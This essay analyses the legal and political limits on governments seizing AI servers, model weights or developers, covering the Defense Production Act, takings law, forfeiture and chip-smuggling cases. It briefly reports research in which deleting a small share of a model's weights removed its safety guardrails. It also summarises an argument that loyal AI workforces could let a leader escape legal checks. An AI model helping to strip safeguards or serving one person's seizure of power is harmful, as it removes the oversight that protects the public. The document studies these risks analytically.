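# Government seizure of private AI servers and models: the legal and political limits

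## What a government can take from an AI company, and how

A government seizes private AI when it takes possession or control of servers, trained models or a whole company without the owner's consent. Private companies known as frontier developers build the most capable AI systems. A government that wants such a system, or wants to keep it from others, can buy access, negotiate for it, forbid the company to offer it, or seize it. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in the Cairo Review, described the United States in 2026 as moving towards "soft" nationalisation, in which state control grows without a change of owner, but not yet pursuing full nationalisation.

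In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, met the head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. US officials threatened to use the company's software with or without its agreement, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). They would have relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance (Rozenshtein, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, 2026). Hegseth wanted to change the terms on which Anthropic supplied a model, which raises different legal questions from taking the model itself. The government could have done this without removing any servers or files.

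### The assets and their owners

An AI model has four main inputs: computing power, data, algorithms, and the people who combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power is the easiest of these for a government to control. Computing power comes from physical chips, often thousands of them in one large data centre, and whoever controls the building can keep others away from them. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can share while keeping their own copy.

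A developer may own few of the chips it uses. Anthropic gets its computing power mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and also from SpaceX, which owns the processors it provides (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). A government that seized only what Anthropic owns would therefore get a small part of the hardware the company depends on.

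The rest belongs to other firms and their lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* examines one expansion in which about $35 billion of debt paid for Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases, and five other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the data centres. The chipmaker Broadcom backs much of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google offers similar support if the data-centre operator, Fluidstack, stops paying. A government that seized one of these sites would face claims from several of these parties, and Anthropic might have the smallest claim to the physical property.

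The building and its power supply are also valuable assets. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years, while its equipment leases from Broadcom run for five. Some planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal ownership of an AI system from the practical ability to run it, which depends on electricity, cooling and network links. Chips are useless without enough of these, and the largest training jobs are hard to move to another site because thousands of chips have to work in sync.

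The developer's most valuable files are stored on these rented machines. The cloud company owns the disks, while the developer normally holds the rights to the model weights and the training code. The weights are the numbers a model has learned, and together with the model's code they form a working model. Much of the training data comes from the internet, and other people may own it. No single property right in American law covers the whole system. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that copyright can protect the code, while trade secrecy can protect the weights, datasets and prompts.

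A state can take the documents an AI company's staff wrote, but nobody owns what the staff know, and a state would struggle to take the judgement they use to choose the next experiment. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on several years of technical work at a frontier developer to argue that there is no fixed recipe for a leading model, and that a handful of researchers can make the difference between leading and trailing. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers there can leave at will.

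The last asset is control over access. A developer that keeps its weights private and sells use of the model over the internet can refuse a customer or close an account. In 2024, OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to imitate the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) cites the case as an example of a power that a company loses once it publishes its weights. The Pentagon wanted this control over access from Anthropic.

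### Why model weights are unusual property

A weights file is a long list of numbers, each assigned to a place in the model. Training sets these numbers largely automatically, without engineers choosing each one. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* concludes that American copyright probably does not protect them, because the law requires a human author and, even with one, the weights may count as purely functional. The position in Europe is also unclear. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* treats the small program that runs a model as ordinary software but finds the legal status of the much larger weights file harder to settle. Because these protections are uncertain, developers rely on keeping the weights secret.

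A government can take a company's secret model weights by copying them. The company keeps its own copy and its service is not interrupted, so customers may notice nothing. But the company loses a form of property, exclusivity, because it is no longer the only one that has the model.

In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects a trade secret as property where state law treats it as such. The case concerned safety data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency, which could use the data to assess rival companies' products. The Court reasoned that the right to exclude others is central to this kind of property, so the owner loses the property interest once others may use the secret, even if the owner still has the data and finds them useful.

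Monsanto did not win outright, however. The Court would find a taking, an acquisition the government must pay for, only for secrets submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when a statute promised to keep them confidential, and only if the statute's own payment scheme fell short. Monsanto had also handed over its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. A developer whose weights the state copied by force would have made no such exchange, which should help its claim.

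Whether copying a model counts as a taking may also depend on what the government does with the copy. If officials published the weights or gave them to a rival, the developer's loss would be much like Monsanto's. If they kept the copy in a secure facility for the government's own use, the developer would still be ahead of its competitors, but it would lose a paying customer and any say over what that customer did. The Court's rule about use by "others" may be broad enough to cover this, but *Monsanto* does not settle the point because the Court's reasoning rested on competitive advantage.

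A government that had the weights could also remove restrictions that the developer had built into the model. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* cites research in which removing 3% of a model's weights stripped out its safety guardrails. That research used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to alter cleanly. Still, a government with its own copy and competent engineers might not need to order the developer to retrain the model.

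A seizure can also fail because models are easy to copy. A state that wants a model out of circulation has to find every copy, including any the developer still has. Meta, which releases its Llama models openly, first tried to remove unofficial copies of one with copyright notices, then gave up as they spread. Once weights are published, a government has little left to seize, since anyone can download them and they are no longer a trade secret. Even a copy kept secret loses value, and jhallard expects a model taken today to fall behind the best closed models within about three months.

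### Seven forms of state action

Governments have milder tools than seizure, and the table ranks seven by how much control the state gains. The right-hand column gives the kind of permission each one usually requires, which varies by country.

| Form of action | What the owner loses | Permission normally needed |
|---|---|---|
| Information demand | Secrecy towards the state | A reporting law or a subpoena |
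| Priority purchase | The choice of whom to serve first; the state still pays | A law that puts government orders first |
| Stop order | Use of the model and the income from it, but not possession | A licensing, safety or export-control law, or a court injunction |
| Compelled service | The right to refuse a customer or a use | A law that clearly allows forced contracts |
| Evidence seizure | Devices, or the secrecy of their contents, during an investigation | Usually a judge's warrant |
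| Requisition | Possession or use of property needed urgently, usually with payment afterwards | An emergency or defence law that covers the property |
| Nationalisation | The whole company | Usually an act of the legislature, with payment |

Only evidence seizure, requisition and nationalisation are seizures in the strict sense. Forfeiture, the permanent loss of property because of its link to an offence, can follow an evidence seizure. Greater state control does not always mean greater harm to the owner. A stop order against a company's only product could ruin the company even if the state takes none of its machines. Requisitioning idle servers at full price might do the owner little harm.

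A developer headquartered in country A might rent 10,000 servers from a cloud company, 6,000 in country A and 4,000 in country B, and keep a complete copy of its weights in each country.

Country A might begin by demanding information from the developer. President Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to report plans for training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and to share the results of safety tests, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The government later revoked the order. Under a similar rule, Country A's developer would send documents and keep all 10,000 servers running.

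Suppose the defence ministry next wants the capacity of 1,000 servers immediately. A priority purchase gives it the same product other customers get, but sooner. The developer receives its normal price, and the other customers wait.

The effect of a stop order depends on whom the government names. If it orders the cloud company to shut the model down inside country A, the 6,000 servers there stop running it, but the 4,000 in country B continue. If it orders the developer to stop everywhere, the developer's managers, who live in country A and face its penalties, may well shut the model down in both countries. The developer still has the weights and can restart the service if the government withdraws the order.

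Compelled service obliges the developer to work for the state on terms it has rejected. Rozenshtein writes that the government can demand either the existing model without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, or a model retrained to remove its refusals. He finds the retrained model much easier to describe as a new product, which makes that demand harder to defend under a law meant for directing existing production. A few of the servers in country A would be enough to meet the first demand, but the second would also need the developer's engineers.

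Police investigating a crime could remove some of the 6,000 machines or copy their disks. Removing machines would take hardware from the cloud company and computing capacity from the developer. Both companies could keep working if the police only copied disks, but the police may leave with the model's weights. Their warrant will not normally authorise a search in country B, so they would need that country's government to help.

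A requisition could give country A the use of all 6,000 local servers. The cloud company would expect payment for the machines, and the developer might seek compensation for losing the use of those it leases. To run the model, the state would also need the weights, the code and people who understand both. jhallard thinks a government could hand an existing data centre to another developer within weeks if that developer could operate it, whereas new chip orders take months or years. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a larger version, in which the US government reserves so much computing power for its own project that nobody else can train a frontier model. She considers this close to nationalisation, though no company would change hands, and notes that experts dispute whether the law allows it.

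Nationalisation gives the state the most, because it takes over the developer itself, along with both copies of the weights and the contracts for all 10,000 servers. Country B could still refuse to recognise the new owner, and the staff could resign. The state would also have to take the shares that carry control. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust elects most of the directors through a special class of stock, and a company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A government that acquired every ordinary share would own most of the economic value but would not control the board.

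### Five kinds of limit

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, neither the legislature nor the executive can take private property for public use without paying just compensation, normally the market value. Free speech protections may also limit the government's power to make a company retrain its model. Rozenshtein writes that if a developer's training choices count as editorial decisions, which courts have not settled, forced retraining would make the company express values it rejects.

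A statutory limit applies when no existing law gives officials the power they want to use. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a review of frontier models before their release. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the administration had no authority to make such a review compulsory and proposed a voluntary one. Congress could grant that authority by passing a law, but it could not remove the duty to pay for a taking that way.

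The judicial limit depends on whether a court will enforce the other limits in time. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests because Congress had chosen not to grant that power. A judge inclined to defer to the government might have read the same law as permitting the order.

Political limits are the ways voters, legislators, investors and allies can punish a government even when it acts within its powers. Republicans attacked Biden's reporting rules as overreach, even though the rules took no property. Political pressure can also work against the company. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to make Anthropic give way.

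Practical limits remain even when the law and the politics favour the state. jhallard imagines a government that wins every legal round against a developer, but researchers and customers leave, and the company it now controls falls behind its competitors. This invented scenario assumes that the staff resist and that the state wins in court, so it shows how coercion could fail but not how often it would. In the two-country example, a new statute could give country A its 6,000 servers and a court could delay the handover, but country A's police still could not reach the other 4,000.

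## Three views of what limits the state

Americans who have written about a government takeover of AI disagree about what would stop one. President Trump says he already has the power to control AI companies, and some writers on the left want the government to use such power to take them over. Libertarians and some lawyers say the government can't legally take anything until Congress has passed a law, the Treasury has paid for it and a judge can review the decision. jhallard expects a determined government to change any law in its way and then ruin the company it wanted to take over.

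### The state can take control, and should

On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote on social media that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. Two days earlier Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed slowing AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI had supported him. Trump called the danger a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. As background, ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of its advanced models.

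The post named no law. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by the end of that week Trump was relying on the DPA and existing national security laws, while experts warned that nobody had tested these tools on frontier models. *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026) reports that he then announced an "AI Force" to watch for bad behaviour, said the existing criminal and civil justice system could handle such behaviour, and promised in the same post not to "hinder or stifle" the industry.

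Trump was arguing against new regulation, and he did not say he would seize anything. Prosecutions, export controls and purchasing bans all leave a model with its owner, but his administration does use these powers as threats. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. During the February dispute, Trump himself threatened Anthropic with "the Full Power of the Presidency", as RTÉ reported. The president therefore claims that the state can control these companies, but the arguments for taking them have come from other people.

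The oldest of these reasons is defence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have its own project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that officials would no more leave superintelligence to a private company than they would have left the atomic bomb to one. He expected the leading developers and cloud companies to join the project more or less willingly rather than by force, through a joint venture or something like a defence contract. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) starts from a similar concern and calls the security of frontier developers a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. The state could accept that responsibility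 without owning the companies or their models.

Aschenbrenner also had a safety motive. He expected AI systems to start improving their successors very quickly, and he wanted a clear chain of command that could slow the work at dangerous moments. Others want to share the wealth from AI, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. His plan is as much about who receives the profits as who runs the models.

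Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, mainly wants to break the owners' private power. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs control. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman writes that people outside the companies can only wonder whether the staff are building "an extinction machine" or exaggerating to attract investors. He also attacks an Anthropic-drafted bill that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50, but a threshold for blocking a release does not by itself make smaller harms lawful.

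Ackerman had described a method of seizure a year earlier, in November 2025, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. AI executives tell the government that national security depends on their products, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has compared AI with the atomic bomb. Ackerman takes them at their word and argues that if AI matters that much, a handful of billionaires should not own it, and only the state is strong enough to take it from them. He expects the AI boom to collapse and the companies to ask for a rescue. The government could then use the DPA to make itself their priority customer, at prices "just pennies shy of confiscatory", and put insolvent companies into receivership. By the time the owners got to court, the military would be running the data centres, and the owners would have to persuade a judge to undo an existing arrangement.

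Ackerman admits that current law is against him. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952, and a year later Congress let the DPA's power to requisition property lapse. He suggests quietly restoring that power when Congress next renews the Act. He also notes that courts were reluctant to intervene in national security cases during the War on Terror, and thinks a threat to add judges to the Supreme Court might persuade it to drop the steel precedent. He is proposing to change the law, whereas Trump says existing law is enough. The plan also depends on the companies running out of money, since a developer that investors still want to fund could refuse near-confiscatory terms and fight them in court. Ackerman concedes that his proposal has little political support at present.

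People with these motives need different amounts of control. A defence ministry may need only secure access to a model, and a safety regulator may need only the power to switch it off. Taxes can spread the profits without changing who owns the model. Only Ackerman's aim clearly requires the present owners to lose control, so he has the strongest reason to want a seizure and the hardest legal case to make.

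### Nothing without a law, payment and a judge

Adam Thierer rejects state control of AI in every form. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that an economy discovers which ideas work through competition. If the government part-owned AI systems, he argues, officials would choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop on political grounds. Thierer counts government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals as "soft" nationalisation and opposes them even when AI companies propose them. He would deal with AI's risks and profits through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. He goes further than critics who care mainly about procedure, because his objection would stand even if Congress authorised a takeover and paid the full price.

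Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacks the law that presidents would use. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), he argues that a statute for mobilising industry in wartime has become a general tool of presidential intervention in the economy. Presidents of both parties have used it to subsidise favoured industries, under an ever wider definition of national defence. Ackerman wants to extend the Act further, but his history of it supports Grabow's point. He quotes the former senator Phil Gramm, who called it "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". The Clinton administration used it to prop up a Californian energy supplier, the Obama administration to subsidise biofuel for the Navy, and the first Trump administration to stockpile ventilators and protective equipment.

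A defender of presidential power could reply that Congress has allowed this. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals of the Act since 1950 and finds that its permitted purposes widened after the Cold War. Legislators had many chances to narrow it. But they have also let it lapse twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, so the president cannot rely on having it in an emergency.

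The R Street Institute's *President Biden's Defense Production Act power grab* says that in earlier emergencies Congress usually passed a special law giving the president the powers he needed. It criticises Trump for using the Act to get ventilators during the pandemic when he could have asked Congress to approve the orders in its relief bills. That example shows that asking Congress need not take long, at least when it is already legislating on the crisis.

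Critics on both sides have objected to using the Defense Production Act on AI. When President Biden relied on it to make developers report on their models, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, objected that disclosure had little to do with producing or stockpiling goods. After the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic, two Democratic senators said in the *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress passed the Act for emergencies and never meant it as a way to "extort American companies" that refuse military demands.

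Alan Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI. In Lawfare, he writes that the DPA's powers of compulsion were designed for steel mills and tank factories and are poorly suited to a dispute over a model's guardrails. Without a new law, a defence secretary and a chief executive settle the limits in private, and the next secretary can renegotiate them. A statute would bind every developer and the next administration, and voters would know whom to blame for it. In the version that LawAI published, Rozenshtein adds that Biden's order makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. Biden's use of the Act was modest, but it can help a later president who wants to use the Act much more broadly.

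In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), J. Benton Heath sees a similar problem in the executive order on AI that Trump had recently issued. He argues that the order rests on broad discretion and is meant to bypass both normal rulemaking and accountability in court. A company that wants to resist such pressure may struggle to find a formal decision to challenge.

Another reason to insist on legal limits before a takeover is that the strongest AI might help a president escape them afterwards. Presidents depend on soldiers, civil servants and lawyers, who can refuse an unlawful order, resign or talk to the press. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to do these people's jobs would remove that check. A leader could command a workforce of AI systems loyal to him alone, while Congress and his political rivals had nothing as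 capable. A court could still rule against him, but it would depend on others to enforce the ruling.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about company executives as well as presidents, and Ackerman's main complaint is about private power. Aschenbrenner considered the government the safer owner because a president answers to courts, Congress and voters in ways that a chief executive does not. But the argument about coups is that those institutions could fail once one person controls the strongest AI. Keeping several rival developers in business would prevent anyone from gaining that control, as long as none of them pulls far ahead.

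### Coercion ruins what it takes

jhallard assumes that when the stakes are high enough, a government can rewrite the law, declare an emergency or use eminent domain, the power to buy property without the owner's consent. Legal limits then affect only how long a takeover lasts and what it costs. jhallard leaves the legal questions to lawyers and does not defend this assumption in detail. The imagined conflict is between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and it runs through several rounds.

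The government first demands a model it already uses, with some of the contract's restrictions removed. Anthropic refuses, and officials use their power to require that government contracts be filled first. They get one checkpoint, a saved version of the model that no longer improves. Within a year it may be worse than what a capable hobbyist can run at home. Anthropic keeps its business customers, and employees who dislike the outcome start preparing for the next dispute.

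The Pentagon then asks for the latest model. Anthropic supplies it without the disputed contract terms, but the model still refuses some requests. It will not help with tasks that appear to be part of an automated killing system. It also will not sort what appear to be intercepted emails and phone calls, because it cannot rule out domestic surveillance. Removing the contract terms does not prevent these refusals, because they come from the model's training.

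Next, the government tries to direct the company's work by demanding a new version of the model that is equally capable but does not refuse. Anthropic replies that no such product exists and that officials cannot specify it, because nobody fully understands how training a model to behave well affects its intelligence. jhallard supposes that the government wins the legal fight anyway and Anthropic has to retrain the model.

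At first, employees work fewer late nights, communicate more slowly and formally, and write documents to protect themselves from blame. They deliver the retrained model, but it takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four important people leave within a month. jhallard expects senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, to go first, because the order affects them most and they are rich enough to give up their shares. Their managers have to reorganise the teams, which delays projects that have nothing to do with the Pentagon.

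Investors now have to consider that the government might take the technology they are paying for. Even before any seizure, the company's valuation falls and it finds new money harder to raise, although it has already promised to spend billions on computing power.

In one scenario, the government guarantees Anthropic's loans and computing contracts because the company's failure would hurt the cloud companies and investors that depend on it. In return, the government demands board seats, regular reports and more secret work. Staff need security clearances, and those without them can no longer discuss some projects with colleagues. Employees who came for the money leave as their shares lose value. Customers leave too, and the company loses the usage data that helped it train new models. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. Ackerman sees a bailout as the public's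 best chance to take over the industry, while jhallard sees it as the point at which the government becomes responsible for a company it has already damaged.

jhallard has some evidence that leading developers are fragile. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but did not regain a place among the leaders. Staff at xAI reportedly used Anthropic's Claude for programming until Anthropic cut them off, which suggests that even a short lag in coding tools matters to a developer. The Meta case shows that money alone does not build a leading team. It does not show that an existing team would fall apart under government orders. The rest of the story needs most of its steps to happen in turn. In a war, for example, many employees might decide to stay and work harder.

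The government could also pressure the whole industry without confronting one company. It could steer chips and electricity towards cooperative developers, speed up visas for their foreign employees and give their competitors more paperwork. jhallard thinks officials would struggle to pick the right developers to favour, because they can measure test scores and willingness to sign contracts but cannot easily tell which team will be ahead in six months. Developers might then put more effort into pleasing the government than into improving their models. In early 2026 jhallard estimated that American developers were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and warned that disruption at home would waste a lead that Washington spends heavily to protect through export controls.

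This argument is strongest against a government that wants AI for defence, though even then some military users prefer a reliable older model. A government worried about safety might welcome a slower developer. Ackerman wants to take power from the owners, and he could accept that doing so weakens the company.

jhallard also explains how the limit could disappear. Developers are trying to automate their own research. A company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers can break under pressure, but one where 15 executives oversee automated work looks more like an ordinary defence contractor, and the government knows how to handle those. A patient government might get control without driving anyone away. In his September essay Amodei cited "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" as a reason to slow down, according to ABC News. If he is right, researchers' power to resist by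 leaving will shrink as AI improves, and legal limits will have to do more of the work.

### The disputed facts

Part of this disagreement is about whom to trust with powerful AI. The rest depends on questions of fact:

- Does any current law let the president take over a model, a data centre or a developer? Trump claims ample power over AI companies, while Ackerman doubts that the DPA allows outright nationalisation.
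- Would Congress pass a new law if the president asked for one?
- How much would the owners have to receive? Ackerman's plan fails if courts insist on the full market price.
- Will judges step in when the president cites national security, and will they do it before the government has control?
- Do employees, investors and customers really leave a company that the state has coerced, and can the state run its models without them?
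- How quickly is automation reducing the number of people a frontier developer needs?
- Can a government get most of what it wants by agreement?
- Could Congress, the courts and the civil service still restrain a president who controlled the strongest AI?

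## When police and customs may seize servers

Police and customs officers already seize servers under laws that neither Ackerman nor his libertarian opponents challenge. These powers show what a state can take, and from whom, without new legislation.

### How American agents get a warrant

Suppose FBI agents suspect that a fraud ring rented servers from a cloud company and ran a language model on them to write fake investment advice. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, the agents need a warrant based on probable cause, and the warrant must describe where they will search and what they will take.

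An agent first sets out the evidence in a sworn statement, and a judge decides whether it amounts to probable cause. In *Illinois v Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court defined this as a fair probability that a search of a particular place will turn up evidence of a crime. That is much less than proof of guilt, and the owner does not have to be a suspect. In *Zurcher v Stanford Daily* (1978), the Court upheld a search of a student newspaper for photographs of a violent demonstration, although the police did not suspect the newspaper itself. The FBI could therefore search the cloud company even if the company knew nothing about the fraud.

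The judge also checks the warrant's description of what will be seized. A warrant for every server in a data centre would cover thousands of unconnected customers, so the agents would name the ring's accounts, the suspected offences and usually a range of dates. Investigators sometimes take more than they described. In 2004, federal agents investigating steroid use had a warrant for the drug-test records of ten baseball players but took a computer directory covering hundreds. In 2010, a federal appeals court sided with judges who had ordered the agents to return the other players' records.

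Federal rules normally give agents 14 days to carry out the search. They may remove or copy the storage devices and sort through the contents later, because doing so on site could take weeks. With a large cloud company, agents often send the warrant to the company under the Stored Communications Act of 1986 instead of entering the building. The company's staff then copy the account and hand over the files while the servers keep running. Agents have more reason to remove hardware when they suspect its owner or when the machine itself is contraband.

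Agents who take property must leave a receipt. Anyone harmed by the loss can ask a judge to order the property's return under Rule 41(g) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, even if the search was lawful. The judge weighs the owner's need for the property against the investigators' need and may let the investigators keep a copy. This remedy works well for a business that needs its machines back but does less for an AI developer, whose main loss would be the secrecy of its model weights.

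### Forfeiture for export offences

A warrant lets the government hold property for as long as it needs the evidence. The government must use forfeiture to keep the property permanently, and smuggled AI servers are an obvious target. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper had led to the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash.

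Criminal forfeiture follows a conviction. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes the case against Greg Lui, a Californian computer dealer whom a grand jury indicted on 29 September. Prosecutors allege that he sent more than $300 million worth of restricted servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In one deal, he allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers and shipped them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. He faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two conspiracy charges.

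Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person convicted of such an offence can also lose the goods involved and the proceeds. Prosecutors must state in the indictment that they want forfeiture, and after a conviction the court decides whether the property has the required link to the crime. The government gets only what belonged to the defendant, so a bank with a claim on the servers could ask the court to recognise it. This matters because the AI industry buys so many of its chips with borrowed money.

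Civil forfeiture is a case against the property itself, and the government can win it without convicting anyone. Since Congress tightened the rules in 2000, the government must usually show that the property was more likely than not linked to a crime, and owners who did not know about the crime can keep their property. But Congress left the customs laws out of that reform, so owners of smuggled servers have less protection than most owners in civil forfeiture cases. When customs officers seize goods that someone tried to export illegally, the government generally has to show only probable cause, and the owner then has to prove that the goods were lawful.

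The government does not pay for property it takes through forfeiture. In *Bennis v Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court let a state keep a car that a man had used to meet a prostitute, without compensating his wife, who owned a share of it and had not known what he was doing. When forfeiture is a punishment, the Constitution's ban on excessive fines lets a court refuse it if it is grossly out of proportion to the offence. A developer should therefore not lose a data centre for filing one false export form.

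### The 2026 seizures in Malaysia and Taiwan

On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The shipment was worth 49.5 million ringgit (about $12.1 million), according to Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026). It was in transit between two Asian countries that officials did not name. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars, reports that the sender had declared the servers as electronic components and that re-exporting them required a trade permit. Customs linked the shipment to a network behind at least five cases. Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026) reports that customs had made no arrests when it announced the seizure on 28 October.

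Malaysia requires these permits under its Strategic Trade Act 2010, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), a notice of the country's trade restrictions. In June, customs officers at the airport had seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit and detained one suspect. The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026) reports that they were investigating under section 12 of the same Act.

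Section 12 may cover fewer chip exports than the government wants. Parliament wrote the Act to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and the ministry extended it to AI chips by a directive in July 2025, under American pressure to stop chips reaching China. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a law firm's guide, finds that on a plain reading an exporter must give notice only if it knows or suspects that the chips may be used for such weapons. In later guidance, the ministry asks for an assessment whenever a chip meets the technical thresholds, according to Popular AI. If a court preferred the plain reading, prosecutors might have to rely on the false declaration instead. Someone who knowingly breaks section 12 faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to 10 million ringgit.

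Taiwanese prosecutors relied on ordinary criminal law to seize servers in a suspected AI chip smuggling case. Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* reports that on 20 May 2026, coast guard officers working for prosecutors in Keelung searched 12 places and seized 50 Supermicro servers. The officers had search warrants, and the suspected offences included forging documents under the Criminal Code, according to Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026). The suspects had allegedly given a false destination on their export papers. Prosecutors valued similar servers at about US$312,500 each, which would make the 50 worth about US$15.6 million.

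On 29 June, investigators searched Supermicro's Taiwan office, a data-centre operator called Chief Telecom, the distributor Albatron and six homes, according to *Taiwan raids Super Micro office as Nvidia chip smuggling investigation widens* (Constantin, 2026). The investigators were now looking for evidence of how the buyers had got the servers. Supermicro's shares fell by more than 9% on the news of the searches.

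Prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery on 24 August, and a ninth in a related case. In the alleged scheme, described in Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), the buyers ordered 130 servers and said they would install them at Chief Telecom, although the defendants knew the site lacked the electricity and bandwidth to run them. An Nvidia manager allegedly told his company that the required checks had been done. Chinese customers received 74 of the servers, and the authorities held the other 56, six more than they seized in May, perhaps because customs had stopped some separately. The American export ban made the smuggling profitable, but Taiwan could prosecute the smugglers for lying to Nvidia and Supermicro without enforcing American law.

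The servers seized in both countries were merchandise, so seizing them interrupted a sale without stopping any customer's service. Seizing a server that is already in use, however, affects everyone who has files on it.

### Other people's files on a seized machine

On 1 March 1990, the US Secret Service searched Steve Jackson Games, a small publisher of role-playing games in Austin, Texas. Agents were looking for a document about the 911 emergency system that a hacker had copied from the telephone company BellSouth. They suspected one of the publisher's employees, who ran an online bulletin board from home, and thought he might have kept a copy at work. They did not suspect the company or its owner, Steve Jackson.

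The agents took several computers, including one that ran the company's bulletin board, where customers discussed games and exchanged private email. It held 162 unread messages. The agents also took drafts of a book that was nearly ready to publish. Jackson asked for his files the next day. The Secret Service kept most of the material until late June, although one of its agents later admitted in court that they could have copied everything and returned it within eight days.

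Jackson's company sued under the Privacy Protection Act, which Congress had passed in 1980 in response to the *Stanford Daily* ruling. The Act stops officials investigating a crime from seizing drafts and other working material from someone who intends to publish it. The main exceptions are when the publisher is the suspect or when someone's life is in danger. Officials who want such material from an innocent publisher normally have to use a subpoena, which the publisher can challenge before handing anything over.

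In *Steve Jackson Games v US Secret Service* (1993), the judge found that the agents did not know on the day of the raid that they were searching a publisher, but that they knew by the next day and broke the law by keeping its drafts. He awarded the company $51,040 ($8,781 in expenses and $42,259 in lost income). He also awarded $1,000 to each person who had sued over their private email, because the Secret Service had taken it without following the Stored Communications Act. He found that someone working for the Secret Service had read and deleted messages.

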